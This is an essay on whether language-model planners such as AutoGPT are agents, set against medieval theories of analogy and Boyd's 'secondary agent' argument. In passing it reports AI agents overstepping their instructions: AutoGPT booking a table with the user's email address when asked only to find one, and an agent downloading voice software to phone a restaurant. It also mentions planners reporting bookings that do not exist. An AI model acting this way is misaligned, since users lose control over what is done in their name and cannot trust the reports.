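# Are AI agents agents? Primary and analogical senses of agency in language-model planners

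## What a language-model planner does, and what "agent" means in different fields

In the software industry, an AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Since 2023, most programs sold under that name have been built around a language model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model proposes a step, other software carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. "Language-model planner", or "planner" for short, is a more neutral name for such a program because it describes the mechanism and leaves open whether the program is an agent.

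Philosophers have long used "agent" for beings that act, and usually for those that act for their own reasons, with the adult human as the standard case. Calling a planner an agent in that sense is a large claim about a piece of software. The word could instead have an unrelated meaning when applied to planners, which would be harmless but easy to misread. Planners could also be agents in a secondary sense that people understand only through the human one. The difference matters in practice because we ordinarily hold agents accountable for what they do, but when an instrument is used, we hold its user accountable.

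### The planning loop

Two programs, AutoGPT and AgentGPT, made the design famous in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a video game company called Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on 30 March, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model it ran on. Users needed some technical skill to install AutoGPT, and a paid OpenAI account. AgentGPT offered much the same thing in a web browser.

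Chatbots of the time answered one prompt, then waited for the user to write another. AutoGPT needed the user only at the start. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the notes that accompanied the code, says that the program "chains together LLM [large language model] 'thoughts'" to achieve whatever goal the user sets. Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?* uses the term "self-prompt" for this, which is accurate enough, since the output of one call to the model becomes part of the input to the next.

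The user types a name and a role for the program and up to five goals. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, combines these into a prompt and adds a list of the commands it can run. For AutoGPT, the list in E2B's *Experimental attempt to make GPT4 fully autonomous* includes searching Google, browsing websites, writing files and executing Python programs. The model replies with text that contains a plan and a command. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

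The model keeps no record of a task between calls, so the prompt has to include everything relevant to the next step. Prompts have a maximum length, and a long task soon exceeds it. AutoGPT's scaffold therefore stored earlier results outside the model and added back whatever seemed relevant, often as a summary written by a cheaper model, GPT-3.5. Many of the early failures seem to have started when the record of an earlier step dropped out of the prompt. The model was then liable to propose the same step again, and the program got stuck in a loop.

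### A worked example: booking a restaurant table

Suppose a user, Anna, types, "Book a table for four on Friday at 7.30 pm, at an Italian restaurant near Central Station, for no more than $50 a head." The planner has her name and telephone number, and its scaffold includes a tool that can read web pages and fill in forms. A successful run might go as follows (the restaurants are invented).

| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold does |
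|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Combines Anna's request with the list of tools and sends both to the model |
| 2 | A plan (find candidates, check prices, check free tables, book, report) and a command to search the web | Runs the search and adds the results to the prompt |
| 3 | A command to open the website of the first result, Da Marco | Fetches the page, shortens it and adds the menu prices to the prompt |
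| 4 | A note that dinner costs about $40, and a command to look for a table on Friday | Queries the booking page and adds the free times, 6.00 and 9.15 |
| 5 | A note that neither time suits, and a command to check the second result, Trattoria Lucia | Fetches the pages and adds what they show: dinner at about $48 and a free table at 7.45 |
| 6 | A command to book the 7.45 table in Anna's name | Fills in the form, submits it and adds the confirmation number |
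| 7 | A message to Anna with the place, time and number, and a command to finish | Displays the message and ends the loop |

Anna supplied the goal, its limits, and permission to use her name. The plan, the choice of Trattoria Lucia, and the judgement that 7.45 was close enough to 7.30 came from the model. The model produced only text and had no contact with the restaurant's website. The scaffold ran the commands in that text, including the booking at step 6, and every effect on the outside world came through it. The scaffold selected nothing, and would also have run a command to book the 9.15 table at Da Marco. "The planner" means the model and scaffold together.

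A planner differs most from older software at step 5. The programmer of a conventional booking script would have had to decide in advance what to do when no table was free at the requested time. Here nobody decided that, and the response depended on tendencies the model acquired in training. A second run on the same request could go differently, because a language model's output is partly random. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how researchers test such programs, lists a language model's control over the order of operations, which is therefore not fixed beforehand, among the features that lead people to call a system more "agentic".

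A run this smooth would have been lucky in the spring of 2023. Users found that AutoGPT strayed from its task, left work half done and presented false information as fact, so Anna might have received a message about a table that did not exist. Six calls with prompts of about 3,000 words each would also have cost around 80 cents at GPT-4's lowest price in 2023, and a run that kept repeating the same steps could cost many times that.

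### What became of the two programs, and how far planners have come

AutoGPT received more than 140,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, but there was very little evidence that it did useful work. Its company raised $12 million in October 2023. The developers have since stopped maintaining the original program, and by August 2026 their project page, *AutoGPT*, offered a platform on which customers build and run "continuous AI agents" for office workflows. Reworkd, the start-up behind AgentGPT, moved in 2024 to software that extracts data from websites. The loop that the two programs made popular has stayed in use longer than either of them, now with much more capable models.

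METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of the change. METR times skilled people on a large set of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. It calls this length the "50% time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and, as of May 2026, at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR considered its tasks at the time too short to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably. The horizon measures how long a human would need for a task, and a planner may take far less time.

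Part of the increase of more than 270 times required little improvement in the systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

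Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use its coding agents, estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would have taken a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would have taken four to eight. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. These are a company's estimates about its own product, and the tasks are not METR's, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes it partly to selection, because benchmarks have to use tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and much real work is messier.

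METR's own latest results support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one to design tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although performance on tasks with checkable answers kept improving. In Anna's request, it is easy to check whether a table is free at 7.45, but whether Trattoria Lucia is a good place to take three guests is a matter of judgement that nothing in the loop tests.

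### Four uses of "agent"

The word "agent" has at least four established uses with very different requirements, so none of these measurements settles whether a planner is an agent.

Chemists speak of bleaching agents, and doctors speak of infectious agents. In this causal sense, an agent is anything that brings about an effect, whether or not it has goals or awareness. Anna's planner and the restaurant's web server are both agents in this sense, since the reservation exists because they ran.

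In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts on it. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in their survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, describe such a system as having sensors that take in the surroundings, a process that makes decisions, and actuators that produce a response. This definition is broad enough that, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a thermostat meets it, with its thermometer, rule about when to heat, and switch. The planner also meets it literally. Search results and web pages are its input from the environment, the model's text selects a response, and the form-filling tool changes the restaurant's list of reservations, which is outside the program.

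But the conventional booking script would also count as an agent in the computing sense, so the label does little to distinguish a planner from it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that since language models arrived, researchers have tended to use "agent" more narrowly, and many treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it works in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, takes instructions in ordinary language, or uses tools and planning. Anna's planner does well on most of these criteria but poorly on the first, since its environment is only a handful of web pages.

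In law and commerce, an agent, such as an estate agent or a literary agent, acts for somebody else, the principal, so that the agent's dealings count as the principal's. Anna's planner looks like an agent in this sense too, because it books in her name and for her benefit. Agency law, the rules on when one party's acts bind another, would determine whether the restaurant could hold her to the booking. People have long mixed up this sense of "agent" with the computing one. Xi and colleagues write that when computer scientists adopted the idea of an agent, they wanted machines that would understand their users' interests and act on their behalf. Advertising for planners relies on the same idea.

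Philosophers use "agent" in both a broad and a narrow sense, as Xi and colleagues note. In the broad sense, an agent is anything with the capacity to act. In the narrow and more common sense, it is a being with beliefs, desires and intentions that performs intentional actions, which are actions explained by the being's own reasons. If Anna had picked the restaurant herself, we could explain her choice by her desire for a short walk from the train and her belief that Trattoria Lucia was close to the station. People who ask whether a planner is "really" an agent have the narrow sense in mind.

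Xi and colleagues accept that an AI agent "is not equivalent to a philosophical agent", but they call it a concretization of the philosophical concept, which seems to me too generous to the computing definition. Making a concept concrete normally means keeping its conditions and filling in the detail. The definition by sensors and actuators leaves out belief, desire and intention, the conditions that distinguish the narrow philosophical concept. Their own history of the field explains the omission. Many AI researchers, including Alan Turing, suggested setting aside whether a machine literally has a mind, because an observer sees only its behaviour. That was a sensible way to get on with building machines, but it means a system can fully satisfy the engineers' definition while it remains an open question whether the system has beliefs, desires and intentions.

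### Why the philosophical use is in dispute

In May 2026 IVADO, a research consortium in Montreal, brought philosophers and computer scientists together to discuss whether they mean the same thing by "agency". Facal's report of the meeting in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026) describes a "genuine tension" between the two vocabularies. AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has an inner life or moral responsibility. Philosophers typically think of agents as members of moral and political communities. Problems arise when people switch vocabularies without noticing and speak of a system's "decisions" or "intentions".

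The restaurant example shows how easily this happens. An engineer can read "The planner decided on Trattoria Lucia because it had a table close to the time Anna wanted" as shorthand for a process in which the available times went into the prompt and a booking command came out. Someone else may read it as a report of the planner's reason, as if the planner had weighed the options and cared about getting Anna a suitable table. The run in the table above is consistent with either reading.

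The speakers in Montreal disagreed about which reading is right. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argued that present language models are not agents in any meaningful sense. In her view, they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and they reproduce statistical patterns in text. She held that their agent-like behaviour is no evidence that they have the capacities agency requires. If she is right, the planner's booking cannot be explained in the way Anna's own choice can, however similar the two bookings look.

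Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University also doubted that AI systems are agents in the philosophers' sense, but on different grounds. He suggested that agency requires interaction with an environment, adaptation to it, and self-direction, meaning the pursuit of one's own ends. He granted that AI systems have the first two but thought they lack the third, because somebody else assigns their goals. Anna's planner fits his description well. It adapted when Da Marco had no suitable table, but the dinner was Anna's idea. The model wrote some intermediate goals for itself, such as checking the menu prices, but these mattered only as means to Anna's goal.

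Jeff Sebo of New York University distinguished three kinds of agency. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive autonomy; intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those states and revise them in response to reasons. He thought the question of whether a system is "really" an agent was badly put, and recommended asking which of these capacities matters for the issue at hand. On his scheme, the planner plausibly has minimal agency, and the dispute is about whether it has intentional agency. Sebo also warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose aims owe much to biology and upbringing. That is a problem for Cossette-Lefebvre's condition unless he can explain why Anna's wish for an Italian dinner is her own but the planner's goal is not its own.

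Facal's report gives short summaries of talks, so it is better evidence that specialists disagree than of who has the stronger case. It does show that the two denials are separable. If an engineer built a planner that generated its own goals and booked dinners nobody had asked for, that might partly meet Cossette-Lefebvre's objection. It would not meet Hattiangadi's, because a system without desires does not acquire one by producing a sentence that states a goal. Conversely, even if someone showed that Anna's planner has something that deserves to be called a belief, perhaps about which tables are free, Cossette-Lefebvre could still reply that the planner is only running Anna's errand.

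Hattiangadi's claim concerns language models, but a planner is a model with a scaffold around it. The scaffold stores Anna's goal and puts it back into the prompt at each step, so the goal shapes what the program does throughout the run. This kind of persistence is part of what we expect of an intention. The engineers' definition doesn't help us decide whether the stored goal is an intention or just a sentence that software copies from one prompt to the next.

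## How one word can have a primary sense and secondary senses

An engineer calls Anna's planner an agent, and a philosopher calls Anna one. The word may have the same sense both times, two unrelated senses, or two senses that differ but are connected. Medieval thinkers sorted words by these three possibilities and built a theory of connected senses. Logicians needed it to study words with several senses in general. Theologians used it to explain how words such as "wise", which people first learn by describing one another, could be true of God, and metaphysicians used it to explain how things that exist in very different ways can all be said to exist.

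### Univocal, equivocal and analogical terms

A term is univocal when it applies to several things in exactly the same sense. "Animal" is univocal as applied to a horse and an ox, since one definition fits both. A term is equivocal when its senses are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* gives a stock example, the Latin word *canis* ("dog"), which could mean a barking animal, a sea creature or a constellation. An analogical term has senses that differ but are related. The stock example is "healthy", which can describe a dog, its food and its urine. The food is called healthy because it helps keep the dog healthy, and the urine because it is a sign of the dog's health.

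Aristotle introduced the example in *Metaphysics* to help explain a harder word, "being". He wanted to know whether a single science could study everything that exists, since things exist in different senses. A horse exists in its own right, but its colour exists only as the colour of something. In Book IV he answers that all the senses of "being" refer to "one central point", as the senses of "healthy" do. A thing can be called healthy because it preserves health, produces it, is a symptom of it or is capable of it. One science can therefore study all of them, but it chiefly studies the primary thing, from which the others get their names. Later writers supplied the examples of the animal, its food and its urine, which Aristotle's passage does not name.

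In *The Names of God*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas identifies the primary sense of a word as the one that appears in the definitions of the others. To explain what healthy food is, we have to mention the health of an animal, but we can explain what a healthy animal is without mentioning food. A univocal term such as "animal" has no such order, since we can explain why a horse is an animal without mentioning oxen.

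A sense can be primary in meaning even if the thing it describes comes later in reality. Medicine's power to heal exists before the animal's recovery, as a cause exists before its effect. But Aquinas explains, in a passage from the Dominican House of Studies' selection of his texts, *Analogy*, that "healthy" applies primarily to the animal, because we know the power to heal only through its effect on animals.

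### Three kinds of analogy

In an analogy of attribution, a word applies to a second thing because of that thing's relation to the first. Food is called healthy because it causes or preserves a dog's health, and urine because it is a sign of that health.

An analogy of proportionality compares two relations. Medieval writers called both a point and a spring of water a "principle", meaning an origin, because a point is to a line as a spring is to a river. Aquinas's own example is that we speak of sight in the intellect as well as in the eye, because understanding is in the mind as sight is in the eye. He explains the difference from attribution with arithmetic. Two has a direct relation to one, since it is the double of one. Six and four agree in another way, because six is twice three and four is twice two:

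6 : 3 = 4 : 2

The comparison does not depend on any direct relation between six and four. Similarly, a spring and a point can both be origins without the spring causing the point or indicating anything about it.

In an analogy of participation, also called imitation, the second thing has an imperfect likeness of something that the first has fully. Theologians used it to explain the goodness of creatures, which they took to reflect God's. The comparison works in one direction only. Aquinas accepts that a creature is like God but not that God is like a creature, much as we say a portrait resembles its sitter but would find the reverse odd.

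The most important difference between these analogies is whether the second thing has the property itself. Healthy food does not have health. Aquinas writes that health "is actually found only in an animal", and the fibre and vitamins that make food good for a dog are not a state of health. In *Analogy, Semantics, and Hermeneutics*, Hochschild (2003) explains that in proportionality, each thing has the property. A spring would be the origin of its river even if nobody had ever drawn a line. In participation, the second thing also has the property, but imperfectly and because of the first.

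In *B.S. Jobs and the Coming Crisis of Meaning* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Brian J. A. Boyd lists "healthy rainforest" among the secondary uses that depend on "healthy person", without saying which kind of analogy he means. One way to tell is by how we would check the claim. We learn whether a food is healthy by studying the people or animals that eat it, whereas an ecologist learns whether a rainforest is healthy by studying the forest itself, including whether seedlings replace fallen trees and whether the forest recovers after a fire. Ecologists call a forest healthy because its condition is to its species and soils roughly as the condition of a body is to its organs, which is an analogy of proportionality. A forest may also improve the health of people who live nearby, but ecologists don't call it healthy for that reason.

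The same check distinguishes two ways in which "agent" could apply to a planner. In an analogy of attribution, all the agency belongs to Anna or to the people who built the program, so examining the planner won't reveal any. In an analogy of proportionality, the planner has something of its own that relates to its bookings as Anna's intentions relate to hers, and researchers can look for it.

### Metaphor and difference of degree

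Metaphors also rely on a likeness between relations, so they are easy to confuse with analogies of proportionality. Medieval writers liked to call a meadow in flower "smiling". For Aquinas, this means only that the meadow is attractive in the way a person is when smiling, just as calling God a "lion" means only that God acts powerfully, as a lion does.

Aquinas distinguishes metaphors from literal uses by what the word signifies. "Lion" signifies an animal with a body, and since he thinks God has no body, the word can't be literally true of God. "Good" and "living" can be, because their meaning doesn't include having a body. In everyday speech, we can also take back a metaphor without changing our view of the facts. Someone who calls a meadow smiling will readily agree that it isn't really smiling. But a customer who says that dog food isn't really healthy is complaining about the food itself.

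Whether "agent" is a metaphor when applied to a planner therefore depends on what its primary meaning includes. If it includes beliefs and desires, and Hattiangadi is right that language models have neither, then a planner can be an agent only in a secondary sense, as when we say that a meadow smiles or that food is healthy. If the primary meaning includes only the pursuit of a goal by suitable means, a program could literally be an agent.

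A difference of degree does not make a term analogical. One wall can be whiter than another although both are white in the same sense, and most medieval logicians treated "animal" as univocal for humans and donkeys even though they considered humans the more perfect animals. Computer scientists who rank systems as more or less "agentic" also use the term univocally, since they place planners and humans on a single scale, where a planner could approach a human. When a term applies by attribution, its primary and secondary senses share no such scale, so better ingredients can make dog food healthier without bringing it any closer to being in good health.

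In a text from the Dominican House of Studies selection, Aquinas adds the qualification that a difference of degree never makes a word non-univocal by itself, but the causes of that difference can. He thought an angel more intellectual than a human, but because their natures differ, he denied that "intellectual" was univocal between them. If he is right, we could not conclude from a planner's high autonomy score that "agent" has the same sense for a planner and a person. We would also need to know whether the same sort of capacity produced the behaviour in both.

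### Aquinas and Cajetan on which analogy to use

Aquinas argues by elimination that "wise" applies to God analogically. It cannot be univocal, because a human's wisdom is a quality distinct from the human, whereas Aquinas holds that God has no qualities distinct from himself. It cannot be equivocal either, because every argument from the world to God would then confuse two senses of a word, and Aquinas believed that philosophers had proved many things about God by such arguments.

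Aquinas also rejects the simplest analogical reading, on which "God is good" means only that God causes goodness, as medicine causes health. *The Names of God* argues that God also causes bodies, so this reading would equally let us say that God is a body, and it can't explain why we apply some names to God and not others. Aquinas holds that God both causes goodness and has it, in a higher form than creatures do.

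A similar objection applies to planners. Anna's phone and the restaurant's web server also helped carry out her plan, but nobody markets them as agents. If a planner were called an agent only because it serves a human agent, the phone should be called one too. Something about how a planner works must explain the difference, although it could turn out to be a superficial resemblance to a human agent.

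*The Names of God* also separates two meanings of "primary". Aquinas holds that people learn names such as "good" from creatures and apply them to creatures first, but that these names belong first to God in reality, because creatures get their goodness from God. People presumably learned to use "agent" from human cases, so the human sense is primary in the order of learning. That doesn't settle whether humans have agency more fully than anything else.

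Aquinas never wrote a systematic account of analogy, and his remarks are hard to reconcile. In *De veritate*, he argues that attribution requires a definite relation that no creature has to God, so he turns to proportionality instead. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he returns to the example of medicine and the animal, and bases the analogy on creatures' dependence on God as their cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether he changed his mind. Hochschild, among others, thinks Aquinas used whichever analogy suited the problem at hand.

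Cardinal Cajetan, a follower of Aquinas, proposed a much stricter theory in *De Nominum Analogia* (1498), in which only proportionality is analogy in the proper sense and attribution is analogy only in a loose sense. Many modern scholars think he misread Aquinas, and several other followers of Aquinas at the time rejected his classification. But Cajetan was trying to determine whether an argument that depends on an analogical term can ever be valid, a question Aquinas had not faced in the same form.

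### Whether an analogical term can carry a proof

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term, called the middle term. "All dogs are animals; Rover is a dog; so Rover is an animal" is valid because "dog" means the same thing both times. Peter of Spain's thirteenth-century logic textbook includes one that fails:

- Everything healthy is an animal.
- This urine is healthy.
- Therefore, this urine is an animal.

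The first premise is true only in the primary sense of "healthy", and the second only in a secondary sense, so no single sense makes both true. The urine is still evidence that the animal it came from is healthy.

John Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, argued that metaphysics and theology need a univocal concept of being if they are to prove anything. By his modest standard, a term is univocal if we contradict ourselves by both affirming and denying it of the same thing, and if it can serve as the middle term of a syllogism. Scotus also argued that we already have such a concept of being. We can be certain that something is a being while doubting whether it is a substance, such as a horse, or an accident, such as the horse's colour, so our concept of being must be neutral between the two.

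The argument from certainty and doubt works for "agent" too. When Anna's booking appears on the screen at Trattoria Lucia, the manager can be certain that someone or something selected the 7.45 table without knowing whether it was a person or a program. She therefore has a concept that covers both. But the concept is very thin, and very little follows from it about whom to blame if four guests don't arrive.

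Cajetan agreed that a proof cannot rely on a term used by attribution, but he thought it could rely on one used by proportionality, as long as we prove something of the second thing only insofar as it is proportionally similar to the first. In the example above, six and four are alike in being doubles of whole numbers, so if we prove that six is even because it is such a double, the proof also holds for four. We cannot conclude that four is divisible by three because six is, since that property depends on more than six being a double.

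A follower of Scotus could reply that "double" has exactly the same sense in both cases, so the example works only because it contains a univocal term. David Burrell, a modern critic whom Hochschild quotes, similarly objects that anyone who calls two things similar should be able to name the single respect in which they are alike. Hochschild defends Cajetan's view that in cases like the eye and the intellect, there is no common feature to extract, only a likeness between relations. That may be true, but then it is hard to tell when a conclusion has gone beyond the likeness. Someone who argues from an analogy therefore has to specify the likeness as closely as possible and show that the conclusion depends on nothing else.

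An argument about responsibility shows how much turns on the kind of term "agent" is:

- Agents answer for their acts.
- AutoGPT is an agent.
- Therefore, AutoGPT answers for its acts.

If "agent" has the same sense in both premises, the argument is valid, but that sense must also make both premises true. The computing sense makes the second premise true and the first false, since a thermostat is an agent in that sense but isn't answerable for anything. The narrow philosophical sense makes the first premise plausible, but the second is then the claim in dispute. If the premises use "agent" in different senses, the argument is invalid, just as it would be invalid to infer that the constellation called the Dog barks because dogs bark.

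If AutoGPT is an agent by attribution, the argument fails for the same reason as the one about urine. Any conclusion about responsibility would concern the people whose agency is the reason we call the program an agent, so we would have to ask what its user and developers did.

Under proportionality, the argument works only if AutoGPT and a person are alike in something close to what makes people answerable, such as the ability to understand a demand for reasons and to change course because of it. Choosing means to a goal, which the two may share, is too weak a likeness, because a cat stalking a bird does that too and nobody expects the cat to answer for it. Even with a closer likeness, Cajetan's condition would allow only the proportional conclusion that something stands to AutoGPT as answering for one's acts stands to a person. That something might be no more than a correction to the software.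 An analogy of participation could support a lesser form of answerability, but only if someone first showed that AutoGPT has a real though imperfect share in human agency, and that the share includes what answerability requires.

Some scholars doubt that a word taken by itself can be univocal, equivocal or analogical. The historian E. J. Ashworth argues that medieval logicians paid too little attention to how a word behaves in different sentences and contexts. Hochschild replies that we can analyze terms and still attend to context, because after judging that two things deserve the same name, we can still ask whether we mean the same by it. Ashworth's point is still a reason not to look for a single answer that covers every use of "agent". "The agent booked a table" and "the agent is to blame" may need separate treatment even when both sentences are about AutoGPT.

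## The argument that AI agents are secondary agents

Boyd's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis is mostly about jobs and political power, and only two paragraphs cover the claim that "agent" is an analogical word. Boyd, a moral theologian, speaks of primary and secondary senses without discussing the medieval distinctions behind them.

Boyd starts from an experiment that Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, ran and described in *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (The New Atlantis, 2023). O'Dell asked AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. The program wrote a to-do list and began searching, and when Google gave poor results, it changed its own code to try another search engine. According to O'Dell, it then used his email address to reserve a table, although he had only asked it to find one. When he gave AgentGPT the same request, it only produced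 a list of restaurants and the address of a booking site. Boyd asks whether programs that can make a dinner reservation deserve the name "agent", and he thinks neither a plain yes nor a plain no is right.

### The argument in steps

Boyd doesn't number his premises, but his answer comes to this:

1. "Agent" is an analogical term, like "healthy". It has a primary use, and secondary uses that depend on the primary one.
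2. A planner has more power to cause its own action than a chemical agent has, but less than a travel agent has.
3. A planner's agency is limited, and we call it limited because there is a greater, primary kind of agency outside it.
4. A planner acts "on its own but toward goals set by its user".
5. Therefore, a planner is a secondary agent.

He uses "agency" to mean the ability to choose among alternatives on a decision tree to reach an end goal. The limits he means are the program's imperfections and its lack of a body. He adds that anyone who has worked in a bureaucratic hierarchy will know this kind of agency.

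Boyd thinks "agent" is analogical because, as with "goodness", "health", "beauty" and "friendship", we don't simply say that a thing has the quality or lacks it. But we don't always give a simple yes or no about "tall" either, and it has a single sense that applies to a greater or lesser degree. Aquinas's rule that the primary sense of a word appears in the definitions of its other senses gives Boyd better support. We can't explain what it is to act toward a user's goals without mentioning the user, who is already an agent. Engineers, however, define agents in terms of sensors and actuators, which we can explain without mentioning people. So AI agents are agents in a secondary sense if "agent" means what Boyd means by it, but an engineer who applies the word in one sense to thermostats and planners isn't making a mistake.

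However, the rule can't establish that planners are agents. A definition of "hammer" also has to mention somebody who hammers, but nobody calls a hammer an agent. Whatever makes a planner different has to come from the words "on its own".

### The scale from chemical agents to travel agents

Boyd's scale has three points, and "agent" has a different meaning at each. Bleach is an agent in the causal sense, a planner is one in the computing sense, and a travel agent is one in the commercial sense. A travel agent is called that because she acts for clients. A traveller who plans her own trip has just as much power to cause her own action, but she isn't a travel agent. A travel agent whose employer made her follow a script would still be a travel agent.

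There is a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. In the causal sense, in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds agency "virtually everywhere", bleach is an agent without qualification. But in the sense that interests Boyd, bleach seems to have no power to cause its own action, since it whitens whatever cloth it touches. The encyclopedia's entry *Action* treats a fire burning a log, a cat stalking a bird and a person knitting a sweater as importantly different sorts of activity. If that is right, bleach does not have a lesser degree of the agency that a travel agent has.

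Boyd could reply that the order still makes sense if we ask how much of the outcome each thing settles for itself. Bleach settles nothing, while Anna's planner settled the restaurant and the time within the limits she gave it. A travel agent could do that and could also ring Anna to suggest that her guests might prefer Saturday. This ranking is reasonable, but it uses one measure for everything. "Agent" would then have one sense, with planners lower on the scale than people, which is the univocal view Boyd wants to avoid.

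### Causal power and dependence on someone else's goals

Boyd describes the planner's position partly by its degree of power to cause its own action and partly by its relation to the user it depends on for its goals. That power can change while the dependence stays the same. In O'Dell's experiment, for example, AutoGPT and AgentGPT received the same goal from the same person, but only AutoGPT made a reservation.

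*From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* (2026), a newsletter article on what people have learned from agent software, describes a more striking case. A user asked an agent to reserve a table, but the booking site OpenTable had none available. The agent found and downloaded AI voice software, telephoned the restaurant and got the reservation. The article reports the story second-hand, so the details may be unreliable, but if it is true, this program had much more causal power than AutoGPT and was still pursuing its user's goal. Conversely, a cat shut in a carrier has its own goal, to get out, but almost no power to achieve it.

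The argument is stronger if it rests on planners' dependence on others for their goals, as Boyd's wording of his conclusion does, rather than on their lack of power. More capable models would still get their goals from someone else. If planners are secondary only because they have less power, they could stop being secondary by improving, and each new model has weakened Boyd's conclusion. The imperfections he noticed in 2023 have shrunk considerably, as METR's time horizons indicate, and a program that can make telephone calls has partly got around its lack of a body.

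Resting the argument on dependence also exposes a gap in Boyd's third premise. A greater agency outside the planner isn't necessarily a primary one. A car is faster than a bicycle, but the bicycle's speed doesn't depend on the car's. Boyd needs a closer connection between human agency and the planner's, and the idea of failure may provide it. A planner that reports a nonexistent booking has failed because Anna wanted dinner, whereas bleach that doesn't book a table hasn't failed at anything. We judge a planner's performance by the purposes of the people it serves, and in that respect its agency depends on theirs.

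The phrase "goals set by its user" is also somewhat too narrow. O'Dell never asked for a reservation, and he joked that the program must have known what he really wanted. His request may have implied a booking, or AutoGPT may have misread him and added that step. Either way, the errand started with O'Dell, but the tendency to turn "find" into "book" presumably came from the model's training or from the instructions in the scaffold. More accurately, a planner's final goal comes from other agents, and developers as well as users influence what the planner takes that goal to include.

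In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from a similar fact. They argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because the systems operate within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Boyd could accept that planners lack genuine agency if "genuine" means "primary". But Formosa and colleagues also deny that the systems show true goal-directed behaviour, which Boyd can't accept because he thinks a planner selects its steps in pursuit of a goal. O'Dell's experiment favours Boyd on this point, because a program that rewrites its search code after a dead end isn't rigid in how it pursues its objective, even though the objective comes from outside.

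### Healthy like food or healthy like a rainforest

Boyd doesn't say whether "agent" applies to a planner by attribution, as "healthy" applies to food, or by proportionality, as "healthy" applies to a rainforest. The answer affects what would count as evidence for his view.

In *On the Principles of Nature*, Aquinas offers a closer model for attribution than the example of food. He observes that people apply "medical" to someone who practises with the art of medicine, to someone who works without that art, such as a midwife, and to instruments, always by reference to medicine. A planner might be an agent in roughly the way a scalpel is medical. A more capable planner would then be no more of an agent than a crude one, and the booking at Trattoria Lucia would be something Anna did using software.

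This reading suits the political part of Boyd's essay, which quotes C. S. Lewis's view that man's power over nature is really a power that some people exercise over others, and asks who instructs AI agents and who feels the effects. But attribution makes it hard to explain why Anna's phone isn't an agent too. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a planner, unlike a scalpel, acts on its own.

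Aquinas's midwife is a more useful example for Boyd than the scalpel. She has skills of her own and works without a physician directing her, but Aquinas says she is called "medical" by reference to an art she lacks. Similarly, a planner could have abilities of its own and still be called an "agent" by reference to human agency. If Boyd argued this, he would have to identify the abilities that justify calling a planner an agent but not a phone.

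Proportionality requires him to do that from the start, because the planner must have something of its own that corresponds to Anna's intentions. If researchers looked for it and found nothing, he would have to withdraw the word or call it a metaphor.

Proportionality doesn't show that secondary agents depend on primary ones. Rainforests were healthy long before there were people, and "healthy person" is primary only in the sense that we understand a forest's health by comparison with a person's. If "agent" works the same way, a planner could be an agent no matter who set its goals. The user's role would be a fact about how people currently use planners, with no bearing on whether the planners' agency is secondary.

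So attribution explains "toward goals set by its user" but not "on its own", and proportionality does the reverse. Boyd's later writing suggests that he has in mind something closer to participation, in which the second thing really has the property but gets it from the first. In *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* (The New Atlantis, 2025), he discusses Aquinas's view of nature as God's art, in which God is the primary cause of all agency and "enables rather than diminishes the secondary agency of mice and men". He then says AI's builders aim to impart agency to their own creations, and that this agency would be secondary for a materialist and tertiary for a believer, "but real".

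The word "real" is hard to reconcile with mere attribution, and "imparting" suggests more than a likeness between relations. But the passage describes what the builders ultimately hope to achieve, so it is only indirect evidence of what Boyd thought about AutoGPT in 2023. In the same essay, he writes that artifacts such as chairs and self-driving cars have no self-determined goals, only functions that people impose on them. He also writes that AI is certainly gaining "a type of agency".

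The 2025 passage is hard to reconcile with taking "secondary" to mean "lesser". It describes people as secondary agents in relation to God, and this takes nothing away from their agency. Believers who accept the doctrine still hold people responsible for what they do. So if a planner has less agency than a person, the reason must lie in what it receives from the agent it depends on and what it lacks, not in the dependence alone.

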